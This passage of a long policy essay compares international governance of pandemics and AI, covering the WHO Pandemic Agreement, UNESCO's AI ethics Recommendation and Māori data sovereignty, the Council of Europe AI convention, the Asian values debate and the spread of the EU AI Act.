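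The Pandemic Agreement has no penalty for export bans, so a frightened government would have as much to gain from imposing one as in 2020. Even the EU's court and Commission did little to deter such bans then.

The contracts with manufacturers would be easier to enforce, because a court can order a company to deliver, as a Brussels court ordered AstraZeneca to do. But the government of the country where the doses are made could still block their export. Article 12 requires the annex to be implemented in a way that facilitates exports, and the strength of that requirement may matter as much as the percentages.

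Poorer states invoke sovereignty too. The Africa Group uses it to get better terms for cooperating, whereas Italy used it to keep an international body out of its health policy. In the resolution adopting the treaty, the Assembly reaffirmed that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources, which is the legal basis for asking for something in return for a virus sample. Malaysia and Colombia both stressed such rights at the adoption.

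### The amended Health Regulations

The treaty depends on an older instrument, the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report outbreaks that could cross borders and allow the WHO's director-general to declare an international emergency. In June 2024 the Assembly amended them to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems, disrupts societies and requires a coordinated response. Under the Pandemic Agreement, that declaration would trigger the manufacturers' 20% commitment. The amendments also committed governments to equity and solidarity, and created an implementation committee and a financing mechanism that the treaty would also use.

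An amendment to the Regulations takes effect for every member that does not reject it or enter a reservation before a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The 2024 amendments therefore entered into force for most of the world in September 2025, while the treaty, adopted less than a year after them, is not in force.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments used vague terms, put political aims such as solidarity ahead of quick and effective action, and would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy. The administration also warned that the WHO could order lockdowns, which was wrong because the Regulations describe the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. The objection to influence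 is harder to refute, because advice that other governments follow can put pressure on one that does not. But the United States had sought strong surveillance duties in the treaty talks, and it has now left both those duties and any say in the annex to other countries.

### What carries over to technology

AI negotiators are likely to face the same choice of whether to settle the general text first and leave the hardest bargain for later. In an ordinary framework convention, the general duties can take effect while states negotiate the details. The Pandemic Agreement has general duties too, but no state can sign it until the annex is done. This protects poorer countries, which would have lost much of their leverage over vaccines if the duty to watch for new diseases had taken effect first. It also delays the supply network and the prevention plans until a dispute about contracts is resolved.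 An AI treaty that required countries to report dangerous incidents now and promised them access to technology later would avoid the delay, but the countries waiting for access would have reason to distrust it.

Developing countries already demand access to AI in the UN's talks, and would probably do so in negotiations over any AI treaty. But they would have less to bargain with than they do over pathogens. A new virus can appear anywhere, so almost every country may one day hold a sample that the others urgently need, whereas advanced AI comes mostly from the United States and China. Other countries can offer data, customers and sites for data centres, but if one country refuses, a company can often find these in another. Love argues that manufacturers can do the same with pathogens.

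Sharing AI also affects the donor differently from sharing vaccines. A vaccine dose sent abroad makes the donor safer too, because it slows an epidemic that might otherwise come back. A powerful AI model sent abroad may help a hospital there, but it may also help someone plan a cyberattack on the donor. Safety would then be a reason to restrict access to AI, whereas in a pandemic it is a reason to widen access to vaccines. AI is easier to share in one respect, because a company that lets another country use its model keeps the model, whereas a dose given away is gone. Computing power, however, is scarce in much the same way as vaccines.

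No government or company wants a virus to spread, but many want AI to advance as fast as possible, so a treaty on AI would have to restrain some of its own signatories. Those signatories could hide their work on AI more easily than a country can hide full hospitals, and governments have not agreed on a definition of an AI emergency comparable to the one in the Health Regulations. If governments took more than five years to agree on sharing vaccines against a common threat, through an organisation founded in 1948, agreement on AI may well take longer.

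## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and Māori data

Governments agreed on a worldwide text about AI much faster than on sharing vaccines. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, decided in November 2019 to draft a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and all 193 of its member states adopted it two years later. Agreement was easier because the Recommendation is soft law, so governments could accept wording that they would have fought over in a treaty. It also deals with culture more fully than most international texts on AI. One way to judge its promises about culture is to ask how much they help a people with no vote in UNESCO, such as the Māori of New Zealand.

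### Values, principles and limits

The Recommendation starts from four values, which Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, summarises as human rights, protection of the environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles follow, including safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and human responsibility. Eleven policy areas, from data and education to employment and health, turn these into tasks for governments. For example, an education ministry that wants software to allocate school places should assess the effects on pupils, make sure that a person or authority stays legally liable for the decisions, and let marginalised groups take part in governing the system.

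Under the Recommendation, governments should respect and promote diversity "consistent with international law, including human rights law", a condition much like the Vienna Declaration's. The policy area on culture encourages governments to use AI, where appropriate, to preserve and promote cultural heritage, including endangered languages and Indigenous languages and knowledge. This covers what governments might do with AI for a language, but not who controls the recordings. On control of data, the Recommendation recognises that states can regulate data generated within or passing through their territories.

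The Recommendation's firmest limits concern surveillance. It says AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. The Recommendation also rejects legal personality for AI and says that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman on the guidelines, called social scoring and mass surveillance invasive and a breach of human rights, but named no country or company.

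The Recommendation says only that AI "should" not be used for mass surveillance, and it binds nobody, so "ban", the word newspapers used, is too strong. China voted for it too. A government can accept the sentence and say that its own cameras are there to prevent crime, since no court or inspector will decide where crime prevention ends and mass surveillance begins. The principles leave even more room for interpretation. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness in AI, which all members of the G20 group of large economies support. The EU has taken it to require bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Kaushik also points out that the Recommendation calls on governments and companies to take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI but doesn't explain what would count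 as appropriate.

Sunstein saw this weakness in agreements on abstract principles. The limit on social scoring at least applies to a specific practice, so a campaigner can cite it against a particular government programme, even if no one can enforce it.

### How a country assesses itself

The Recommendation called for two tools to put it into practice. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a whole country, and Chile was the first to complete it. The process there had three stages:

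1. Researchers filled in a long questionnaire on the country's laws, institutions, society, skills and infrastructure. UNESCO worked on this with the Chilean government and a consulting firm.
2. In 2023 the project consulted more than 300 people, including AI experts, civil society groups and members of the public, about their priorities and worries.
3. The final report, UNESCO's *Chile*, combined the results and added a roadmap for the government.

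UNESCO and the consulting firm PMCG launched the work in Ukraine with a public event in Kyiv, according to PMCG's notice *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

Chile's strengths included fast internet connections and good online public services. However, 70% of urban households had high-speed fixed internet in 2022, compared with 10% of rural ones, and the country spent only 0.34% of its GDP on research and development in 2020. UNESCO recommended stronger laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under a regulator's supervision. It also proposed AI strategies for individual municipalities and a working group on how AI affects culture. These last two proposals allow for local differences, though a working group is a modest result for the policy area on culture.

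It is hard to tell how much the assessment changed. UNESCO (2025), in a submission to a UN commission, lists what Chile did afterwards, including a framework law on cybersecurity, a new agency to enforce it, a technical standard for open data and a relaunched data portal. But the government had sent the cybersecurity bill to Congress in March 2022, before the consultation. The assessment may have helped the bill advance, and may have had more influence on the data measures. UNESCO runs the assessments and reports on their success, so its account needs some caution.

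In November 2025 UNESCO said that over 70 countries, more than a third of its members, were carrying out the assessment, but this figure includes unfinished work. Bangladesh published its report that month. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) covers the launch of India's report at a summit in New Delhi, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes El Salvador's assessment. Donors pay for much of this work. Projects funded by an American foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission account for 57 country assessments, if none is counted twice. This funding gives poorer countries advice they might not otherwise be able to afford, but it also means that donors' choices partly determine which countries are assessed.

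The results do not rank countries either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the method as a diagnostic process for one country rather than a fixed scale for comparing the content of policies. Without a ranking, a government may speak more frankly about its weaknesses, but a government with poor results also faces little embarrassment abroad.

### What happens to a state that ignores it

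UNESCO's constitution requires members to do little more than submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it. Roberts and colleagues note that states have faced no repercussions for failing to implement the Recommendation, and that by March 2023 fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO on its tools. Participation has since grown, which suggests that money and technical help can bring governments in without penalties. But those governments joined a free assessment, which is easier than giving up a surveillance system.

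The United States never voted for the Recommendation because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again, objecting to UNESCO's social and cultural causes, its focus on the UN's development goals and Palestine's membership. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year, so this one takes effect on 31 December 2026.

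The United States had no real obligations on AI under UNESCO, so leaving does not free it from any. UNESCO loses about 8% of its budget and any say over the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) summarises a board meeting where members were already worried about money and withdrawals. The readiness assessments may suffer less than other programmes, since many of them rely on separate donors.

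### How Te Hiku Media taught a computer Māori

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, that serves the local iwi (tribes). Its archive holds decades of recordings of elders who grew up speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. Schools had punished many of that generation for speaking it, and only about 4% of New Zealanders can now hold a conversation in it. Learners needed transcripts to make full use of the archive, but few people were fluent enough to write them, so Te Hiku decided to build software to transcribe the recordings.

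Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts. In 2018 Te Hiku put written Māori sentences on a website and asked people to read them aloud, so each recording already had a transcript. It ran the collection as a competition between teams, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku's engineers trained a first model on the recordings with free software from Mozilla. By 2024 a later version, built with tools from Nvidia, transcribed te reo with about 92% accuracy.

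Lionbridge, an American company that collects language data for technology firms, offered to pay for recordings of Māori speech, but Te Hiku refused. Its leaders expected outside companies to use the recordings to build products and then sell the language back to Māori. This is the same story as the school laptops in the Coloniality pattern, except that this community already had a local organisation that could build the software itself.

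Te Hiku then wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under it, Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people who gave it, whereas an ordinary licence treats the licensor as the owner. Anyone else who wants to use the data must ask first, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass benefits back to Māori. The licence also rules out uses such as surveillance and discrimination.

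Te Hiku's licence binds only those who get their data from Te Hiku. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on audio from the internet, including more than a thousand hours that OpenAI classed as te reo Māori. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's archive, so it never had to ask for permission. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but a licence gives no control over recordings that others have put online, and nobody owns a language under copyright law. A right that bound everyone would have to come from legislation passed by a state.

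### CARE and open data

Te Hiku's rules closely resemble the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published in 2019. The letters stand for four demands:

- **Collective benefit:** the people whom the data describe should gain from its use, as a group.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide who uses it and how.
- **Responsibility:** whoever works with the data has to show how the work supports that people's self-determination.
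- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that no one had planned.

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) concludes that Indigenous people should help design any AI project that uses their knowledge. A consent form at the end would not meet that standard.

Many scientists and governments follow a different norm, open data, under which publicly funded data should be free for anyone to reuse. UNESCO supports both norms. Its AI Recommendation says states "should promote open data", and its 2021 Recommendation on Open Science calls for infrastructure that follows both the CARE principles and the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable data).

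FAIR and CARE are easier to combine than they look. Te Hiku could list its recordings in a public catalogue, store them in a standard format and state whom to ask for access. A researcher could then find them and, with permission, reuse them. The main difficulty is open licences, because a licence that lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose gives up the authority to control it, and nobody can recall copies already made. The Open Science text allows restrictions to protect sensitive knowledge, so a community can ask for an exception, whereas CARE starts from the community's authority over its data.

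The readiness assessment leans towards openness. The legal questions that UNESCO describes cover a country's score on an open data index, whether it has signed the Open Data Charter and whether it has a framework for sharing data. A country would gain nothing on these measures by letting an Indigenous people refuse to share its data. According to The Daily Star's *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*, the assessment criticised Bangladesh for not building large open datasets in Bangla, let alone in Indigenous and marginal languages. Open data makes sense for Bangla, which has the backing of a state and well over 200 million speakers. But if the government put the speech of a small people in the country's hills online to improve its score, it could do what Te Hiku was trying to prevent.

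There is still a serious case for openness. A thematic brief from a UN scientific panel, published in November 2026, reports that AI performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get around its safety protections more easily. If te reo stays weak in the assistants that most Māori children use, the children have one more reason to speak to them in English. Closed data also shuts out small developers and university researchers, who cannot build their own collections, while a company of OpenAI's size can find other sources. Te Hiku itself relied on free software that other people had chosen to share.

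Te Hiku could reply that Mozilla's programmers chose to give their work away, and that it asks only for its own speakers to have the same choice. It responded to the state of the language by building good tools itself. That worked partly because it had a trusted radio station, a large archive, capable engineers and, from 2019, a government grant of about NZ$13 million over seven years. Most small languages have none of these. Their speakers may have to choose between a poor product from a foreign company and no product, and some could reasonably prefer to share their data. CARE allows for that, since a people with authority over its data may decide to open it. The principles don't settle who speaks for the people when its members disagree.

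### Whom a text between states protects

New Zealand is a member of UNESCO and voted for the Recommendation, but Māori cannot join as a people. The Recommendation gives states the power to regulate data, so Māori can get that power, like anything else the text offers them, only through the New Zealand government.

The interests of Māori and the New Zealand government do not always match. In November 2021, the month UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, the Waitangi Tribunal reported on a Pacific trade agreement whose digital trade rules limit how far governments may restrict the flow of data abroad. The tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that these rules put Māori interests at significant risk and that the government had failed in its duty to protect them. New Zealand exercised its digital sovereignty by signing the agreement, but this made it harder for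 Māori to control their data.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) comes closer to what Te Hiku wants. It recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and to set their own priorities for development. But it too was made by states, and it is not binding. New Zealand, one of four countries that voted against it, endorsed it only in 2010.

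The Recommendation protects Māori to the extent that New Zealand's courts, voters and ministers want it to. That may give Māori some protection, since the country has a tribunal that publishes its criticism of the government, and the country also funded Te Hiku's research. An Indigenous minority whose government regards its language as a threat would get much less from the same text. That government could even quote the text to defend itself, describing a state-run archive of the minority's speech as heritage preservation.

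### The case that AI rules neglect culture and development

In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI rules overlook two kinds of human rights. Cultural rights, based on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, include the right to take part in cultural life and the right of communities to preserve and pass on their heritage. The right to development, set out in a 1986 UN declaration, entitles peoples and individuals to take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and to benefit from it.

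Generative AI can copy a community's traditional patterns without credit or payment. AI systems also reflect assumptions about how people live. One European project calculates insulin doses from pictures of meals, and its accuracy varies with eating habits such as the Ramadan fast. A model trained without data on those habits could give a diabetic the wrong dose, so it needs cultural knowledge to be safe.

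The rules leave this gap because of how they divide responsibility. Most of them protect an individual from a particular system, but a language may lose ground because dozens of systems work better in English, even though no developer has broken a rule. Kriebitz and colleagues complain that governments have not set out what the developers of large models owe to cultures in such cases, or what the right to development requires of states. They add that narrow legal definitions of "high-risk" AI can miss cultural harm. As a model for the right to development, they cite climate law, under which all states share responsibility but their duties vary with their means.

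The readiness assessments support the point about development. A rule that AI must be fair does little for people whom no system was built to serve. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas were connected to the internet, compared with 44% in towns. In South Africa, 15% of the population had basic computer skills, compared with a world average of about 44%. In Senegal, farming tools and environmental models that relied on data from French-speaking cities failed in the countryside and in local languages.

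Even people who measure responsible AI find development hard to measure. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) matches the Recommendation's policy areas with its own indicators. It lists one for cultural and linguistic diversity but none for development and international cooperation.

Some governments would not accept the argument's starting point. Kriebitz and colleagues acknowledge that several Western states have been reluctant to treat the right to development as binding. The reluctance is partly about money, but there is also a problem of principle, because a right that belongs to a whole people is usually claimed by its government, and governments have moved minorities off their land and suppressed their languages in the name of development. Kriebitz and colleagues mention this too, and want both rights to operate within human rights law as a whole. That helps in theory,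 but in a dispute over a data centre that would take an Indigenous community's water, both sides could still appeal to the right to development, and the government would usually decide.

### UNESCO's defence

Kriebitz and colleagues exempt the Recommendation from much of their criticism because it addresses cultural diversity and Indigenous peoples, but they object that nobody can enforce it.

UNESCO's defenders argue that it was reasonable to give up enforcement in exchange for wide agreement. Audrey Azoulay, then its head, called the text the first global framework of its kind and stressed that states are responsible for applying it. Countries as different as China and France would hardly have adopted binding rules on surveillance in two years, and probably not in ten. Other agreements have since built on the shared text. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes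 that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned their Santiago Declaration with its principles. UNESCO's approach also fits the finding that experts across the world already name much the same values. If so, countries mainly lack the capacity to act on them, and UNESCO's assessments, training and network of more than 100 experts are a sensible use of its money.

UNESCO says its work with Indigenous and local knowledge shows how AI can respect data sovereignty and still make traditional knowledge useful, for instance in managing ecosystems. It has also set up a coalition for linguistic diversity and is considering how the coalition could improve the data that companies train their models on.

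The defence is convincing where countries lack capacity. A country with no data protection authority needs one before it needs a penalty for misusing AI, and a diagnosis can help it set one up. The defence is much less convincing where a government has the capacity to act but does not want to, as is usually the case with mass surveillance and often with minorities. More training would not have changed New Zealand's position on digital trade, for example.

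UNESCO could do more for peoples like the Māori without a treaty. It could add questions to the readiness assessment about whether Indigenous peoples control data about themselves, and ask both Indigenous institutions and the government to answer. States could still ignore the results, but an unfavourable answer would at least appear in a published report. A binding text would not necessarily serve Māori better, since Kriebitz and colleagues find no explicit recognition of collective rights in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

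## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights

Unlike UNESCO, which won the agreement of all its members by making nothing binding, the Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty with a smaller group of governments that shared its values, and left them a good deal of freedom in how to carry it out. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Two years later it has 21 signatories and one ratification, so it is not yet in force.

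### Who negotiated and who signed

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, though its 46 member states include all 27 EU members, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. Its ministers began to examine a treaty on AI in 2019 and adopted the final text in May 2024. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), they also opened the talks to interested non-member states that shared its values and aims. Eleven joined. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. Japan was the only one from East or South Asia, and no African government took part. By choosing these negotiating partners, the Council avoided some of the hardest disagreements about values.

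Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, listed the signatories in October 2026. Fifteen are Council members outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine. Of the eleven outside states, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. The EU signed as a body, and none of its members signed separately. The Council of Europe counts all members of the G7 group of large economies among the signatories, so it must be counting France, Germany and Italy through the EU.

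The EU is also the only party to have ratified. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, which do not include the EU. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth. Even if four more governments had ratified the day after the register's October list, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

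States that took no part in the negotiations cannot join the treaty until it enters into force. After that, they need an invitation, which requires the consent of every party. Kenya and Indonesia, for example, would have to wait to be invited to join a treaty they did not help draft.

### What a party has to do

Suppose a city uses software to flag suspicious benefit claims, and officials stop a woman's payments because of its warning. Under the Council of Europe's (2024) treaty text, her government must ensure that someone has documented the system, that she can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority with the power to act. It must also have measures for assessing the system's risks throughout its use, and an independent body to oversee compliance.

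Other articles deal with dignity, equality, privacy, reliability, elections and the independence of courts. Each government must assess whether to ban particular uses of AI, but the treaty bans none. It is meant to make governments apply their existing human rights commitments to AI, and it creates no new rights.

That makes the duties less uniform than they look, because the parties have not all accepted the same rights. The United States, for example, has never ratified the UN conventions on the rights of the child and of persons with disabilities. The drafters referred to domestic law in the article on these two groups so that it would also fit countries that have not ratified the conventions.

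The treaty uses the same definition of an AI system for all parties. The drafters took it from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to bring the terminology of different AI rules closer together. Agreeing on a definition was a coordination game in which nobody had much to lose.

### Companies and national security

The treaty treats public authorities and private companies differently. Governments must apply it to their own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that screens benefit claims for a city. For everything else companies do with AI, each government must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

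Three signatories have filed declarations on how they will cover private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them directly, the EU will do so through its own AI law, and Ukraine chose other measures. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the treaty's rules on information and complaints would cover the bank in Norway, whereas Ukraine could in principle rely on an industry code. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to choose. The American choice would matter most because most leading AI companies are in the United States.

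No party has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. A party must apply it to police who use facial recognition to find a burglar, but need not apply it to an intelligence service that uses the same software on a suspected spy, although the service must still respect international human rights law. Governments will usually decide for themselves where national security begins. Research on systems that nobody can use yet is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

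### Did weak duties buy the signatures?

PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, had always held that the treaty should cover private companies. It approved the draft unanimously in April 2024, Agence Europe reported, but regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the campaign group CAIDP. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement. The digital rights group Access Now says in *UN Global Digital Compact* that the many exceptions in this treaty and the EU's law "make a mockery" of claims to govern AI by human rights.

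The published drafts support the critics. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares them with the final text. The first draft, from June 2022, covered both private and public bodies. It gave individuals specific rights, including access to records and review by a human being, and provided for bans on systems with unacceptable risks. The next draft dropped the bans, and the July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights. The July draft still gave people a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, but the final text requires governments only to "seek to ensure" that people find out, "as appropriate for the context".

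Civil society groups blamed the United States, among others, for weakening the text and for keeping them out of the drafting sessions. Stoyanova could not confirm which governments wanted which changes because the Council keeps their positions secret, and its secretariat refused her 2025 request for the records.

Stoyanova's article also offers the best reply. The 2020 feasibility study recommended considering a framework convention because detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept general ones. Stoyanova adds that general duties need not be weaker. Under the EU's law, a tool for examining asylum claims can be exempt from the strict rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The treaty has no such exemption, so its general duties apply to the tool whenever it could interfere with someone's rights. The drafters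 also expected that governments choosing the lighter option for companies would do more over time. Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Council's secretary general at the signing, called the treaty "a strong and balanced text", as Irish Tech News reported.

General wording can grow stronger, but usually because a court or regulator keeps applying it to new cases. The argument for the bargain also depends on states accepting the duties, and so far all but one have only signed. The exception already had a stricter law of its own. The United States may have won concessions, but it has not ratified. It is still early to call the bargain a failure, though. The Council's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2001, took effect in 2004 with few parties, and now has about 80, including the United States and many countries outside Europe.

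### Latitude with a court and without one

The European Court of Human Rights has long had to apply one list of rights to countries with different customs. It does this by giving states some latitude in how they apply a shared right, known as the margin of appreciation. The classic case began in 1971, when police in London seized more than a thousand copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for schoolchildren that was translated from Danish and had a chapter on sex. An English court convicted the publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. He complained in Strasbourg that Britain had violated his freedom of expression. The book was freely available in Denmark and several other countries, so it was hard to argue that every democracy needed to suppress it.

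In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) the judges nevertheless found no violation, by 13 votes to 1. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are necessary to protect morals, and the judges found no uniform European conception of morals. They thought national authorities were better placed to make the first assessment because they knew their own society. But the Court would still review that assessment, since the margin of appreciation "goes hand in hand with a European supervision". States usually get a narrower margin where most of Europe agrees, or where an intimate part of someone's life is at stake.

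The margin of appreciation, the Court's doctrine for the European Convention, does not formally apply to the AI treaty, but the treaty has something similar. Its explanatory report grants parties a "margin of flexibility" because their legal systems, traditions and practices differ. Governments may "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose data protection and discrimination laws already meet the treaty's requirements need not pass an AI law. Lawyers call it functional equivalence when different institutions or rules achieve the same result. The drafters also barred governments from citing domestic law to justify falling short of their international obligations.

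The main difference is that no court supervises this flexibility. Within two years of joining, each party will send its first report to a Conference of the Parties, which is made up of government representatives. The Conference can discuss these reports, make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but the woman who lost her benefits could not take her case to it.

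Other governments are unlikely to take up a victim's complaint. An export ban hurts neighbouring countries, which gives them a reason to object. But if a party to the AI treaty uses software to mistreat its own citizens, another party such as Norway loses almost nothing, and would lose some goodwill by complaining. Human rights agreements therefore depend heavily on letting victims themselves complain. The European Convention allows this, but the AI treaty does not provide for it at the international level.

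In Council member states, victims can still go to the Strasbourg court under the older European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), a case that began before Russia's expulsion from the Council, the Court ruled for a man whom the Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition after he carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. It found violations of his privacy and his freedom of expression without any AI treaty. Stoyanova notes that the Court's judges often consult other Council treaties when they interpret the Convention. The AI treaty may gain some force that way. People in Japan, Canada and the United States cannot sue their governments in Strasbourg.

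### The Asian values debate

In the 1990s, people were already arguing bitterly over how much allowance to make for culture. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, argued that Asians put family, community and order before individual liberty, and that firm government had made their countries rich. In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for the world conference on human rights in Vienna. In the Bangkok Declaration they accepted that human rights are universal. But they asked for "national and regional particularities" to be borne in mind, stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and opposed making development aid conditional on human rights.

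The Vienna Declaration, adopted three months later, kept the phrase about particularities almost word for word alongside the duty to protect all human rights, so both sides could claim the text as their own. More than a hundred Asian civil society groups, whose views their governments had not represented, had already held their own meeting in Bangkok that March. They declared that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate universal rights, including the rights of women.

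The Indian economist Amartya Sen made the best-known reply in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He pointed out that Asia is home to about 60% of humanity and has no single set of values. Asian traditions contain arguments for freedom as well as for obedience. The Indian emperor Ashoka issued edicts on tolerance in the third century BC, and Confucius advised a pupil to tell his prince the truth even if it gave offence. Western thought has its own authoritarians, including Plato, and the idea of equal liberty for everyone is fairly recent anywhere. Sen also rejected the argument that authoritarian rule helps economies grow. Studies across many countries had found no clear link between the two, and Botswana had grown fast as a democracy.

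Sen's history shows that a government cannot treat its tradition as unanimous. It is weaker evidence that rights are universal. Ashoka was an absolute ruler, and his subjects could not enforce the tolerance he granted them. A defender of Asian values could accept every example and still say that most people in a particular country today prefer order to liberty. Testing that claim would require letting people answer freely, and the governments that relied most on the argument often restricted the press and the opposition.

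### Wong's argument and its test

The same dispute has returned over AI. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes two ways a government can use culture to excuse a violation. It can claim that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, so there is nothing to violate, or that the culture has a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Many writers on AI propose human rights as the remedy because these are meant to be universal and enforceable.

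Wong objects that defenders of the human rights approach have neglected the cultural objection, although theorists of human rights have argued about it for decades. As a result, rules built on human rights may not work as expected in non-Western settings. The theory is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain what role culture should play or why it should play none. Wong would keep the human rights approach but make cultural values an essential part of it, for both philosophical and practical reasons.

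Culture can help to decide what a right requires, and it can also be used to justify exceptions to rights. The legal scholar Cao argues against the exceptions: human rights need not accommodate cultural practices that harm them, because cultural exceptions "whittle away the very principle" and women suffer most. Wong's solution may look like a concession to the governments that use culture as an excuse, and its success depends on whether it can keep the two uses apart.

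In a country where families traditionally hear a diagnosis together, a hospital might use an AI system to read a woman's scan and software that sends the result to her husband and parents as well as to her. A privacy rule written with only the individual in mind would forbid this without her signed consent. Someone who followed Wong's advice would ask what people there expect privacy to protect, and might allow family notification as the default if the patient can easily refuse it. Here Wong's solution improves on a human rights approach that ignores culture, because the rule still protects her and people are more likely to follow it.

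Suppose the interior ministry of the same country installs facial recognition on every street and says that its people value order above privacy. The same inquiry into local values would not by itself expose this as an excuse, because the ministry can produce scholars and surveys to support its claim, while people who disagree may be afraid to say so. The inquiry works worst under governments that silence their critics, where such an excuse is most likely.

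Two safeguards would help. The first is letting the person affected refuse, as the patient could and the pedestrian cannot. The second is having an outside body examine the government's claim, as the Strasbourg judges did in Handyside's case before accepting it. Wong's solution does not itself include either safeguard. His later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), still treats the matter as unsettled and lists questions for research.

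The Council of Europe's treaty gives culture the kind of role Wong asks for, since governments may adapt their measures to national traditions but may not use those traditions to escape their obligations. It also requires governments to consult the public on important questions about AI, which could show whether people hold the values their government attributes to them. But this duty applies only "as appropriate", and according to the explanatory report, governments decide the topics, frequency and form of the consultation.

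## The EU AI Act abroad: imitation, adaptation and South-East Asia's voluntary guide

Governments can also adopt foreign AI rules without signing a treaty. The obvious model has been the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which legislators passed in 2024, a few months before the Council of Europe opened its treaty for signature. South Korea and Vietnam have since passed laws that borrow from it, and Brazil's Senate has approved a bill that borrows more. EU officials had come to recommend the EU's plans to ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but the ministers chose a voluntary guide.

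### How rules spread without a treaty

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to countries that never agreed to them. Companies that have changed a product for the EU may sell the changed version everywhere, and governments may copy the EU's laws. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg confirmed to the US Congress that Facebook would extend the changes it was making for the GDPR to users worldwide. The British policy institute Chatham House cites this example but questions how much such changes have altered the companies' conduct.

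Bradford names five conditions. The EU's market must be too large for companies to give up. The EU needs officials who can enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict, because a company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell anywhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which may go abroad if it is taxed. Finally, making one version for the whole world must be cheaper for a company than making several.

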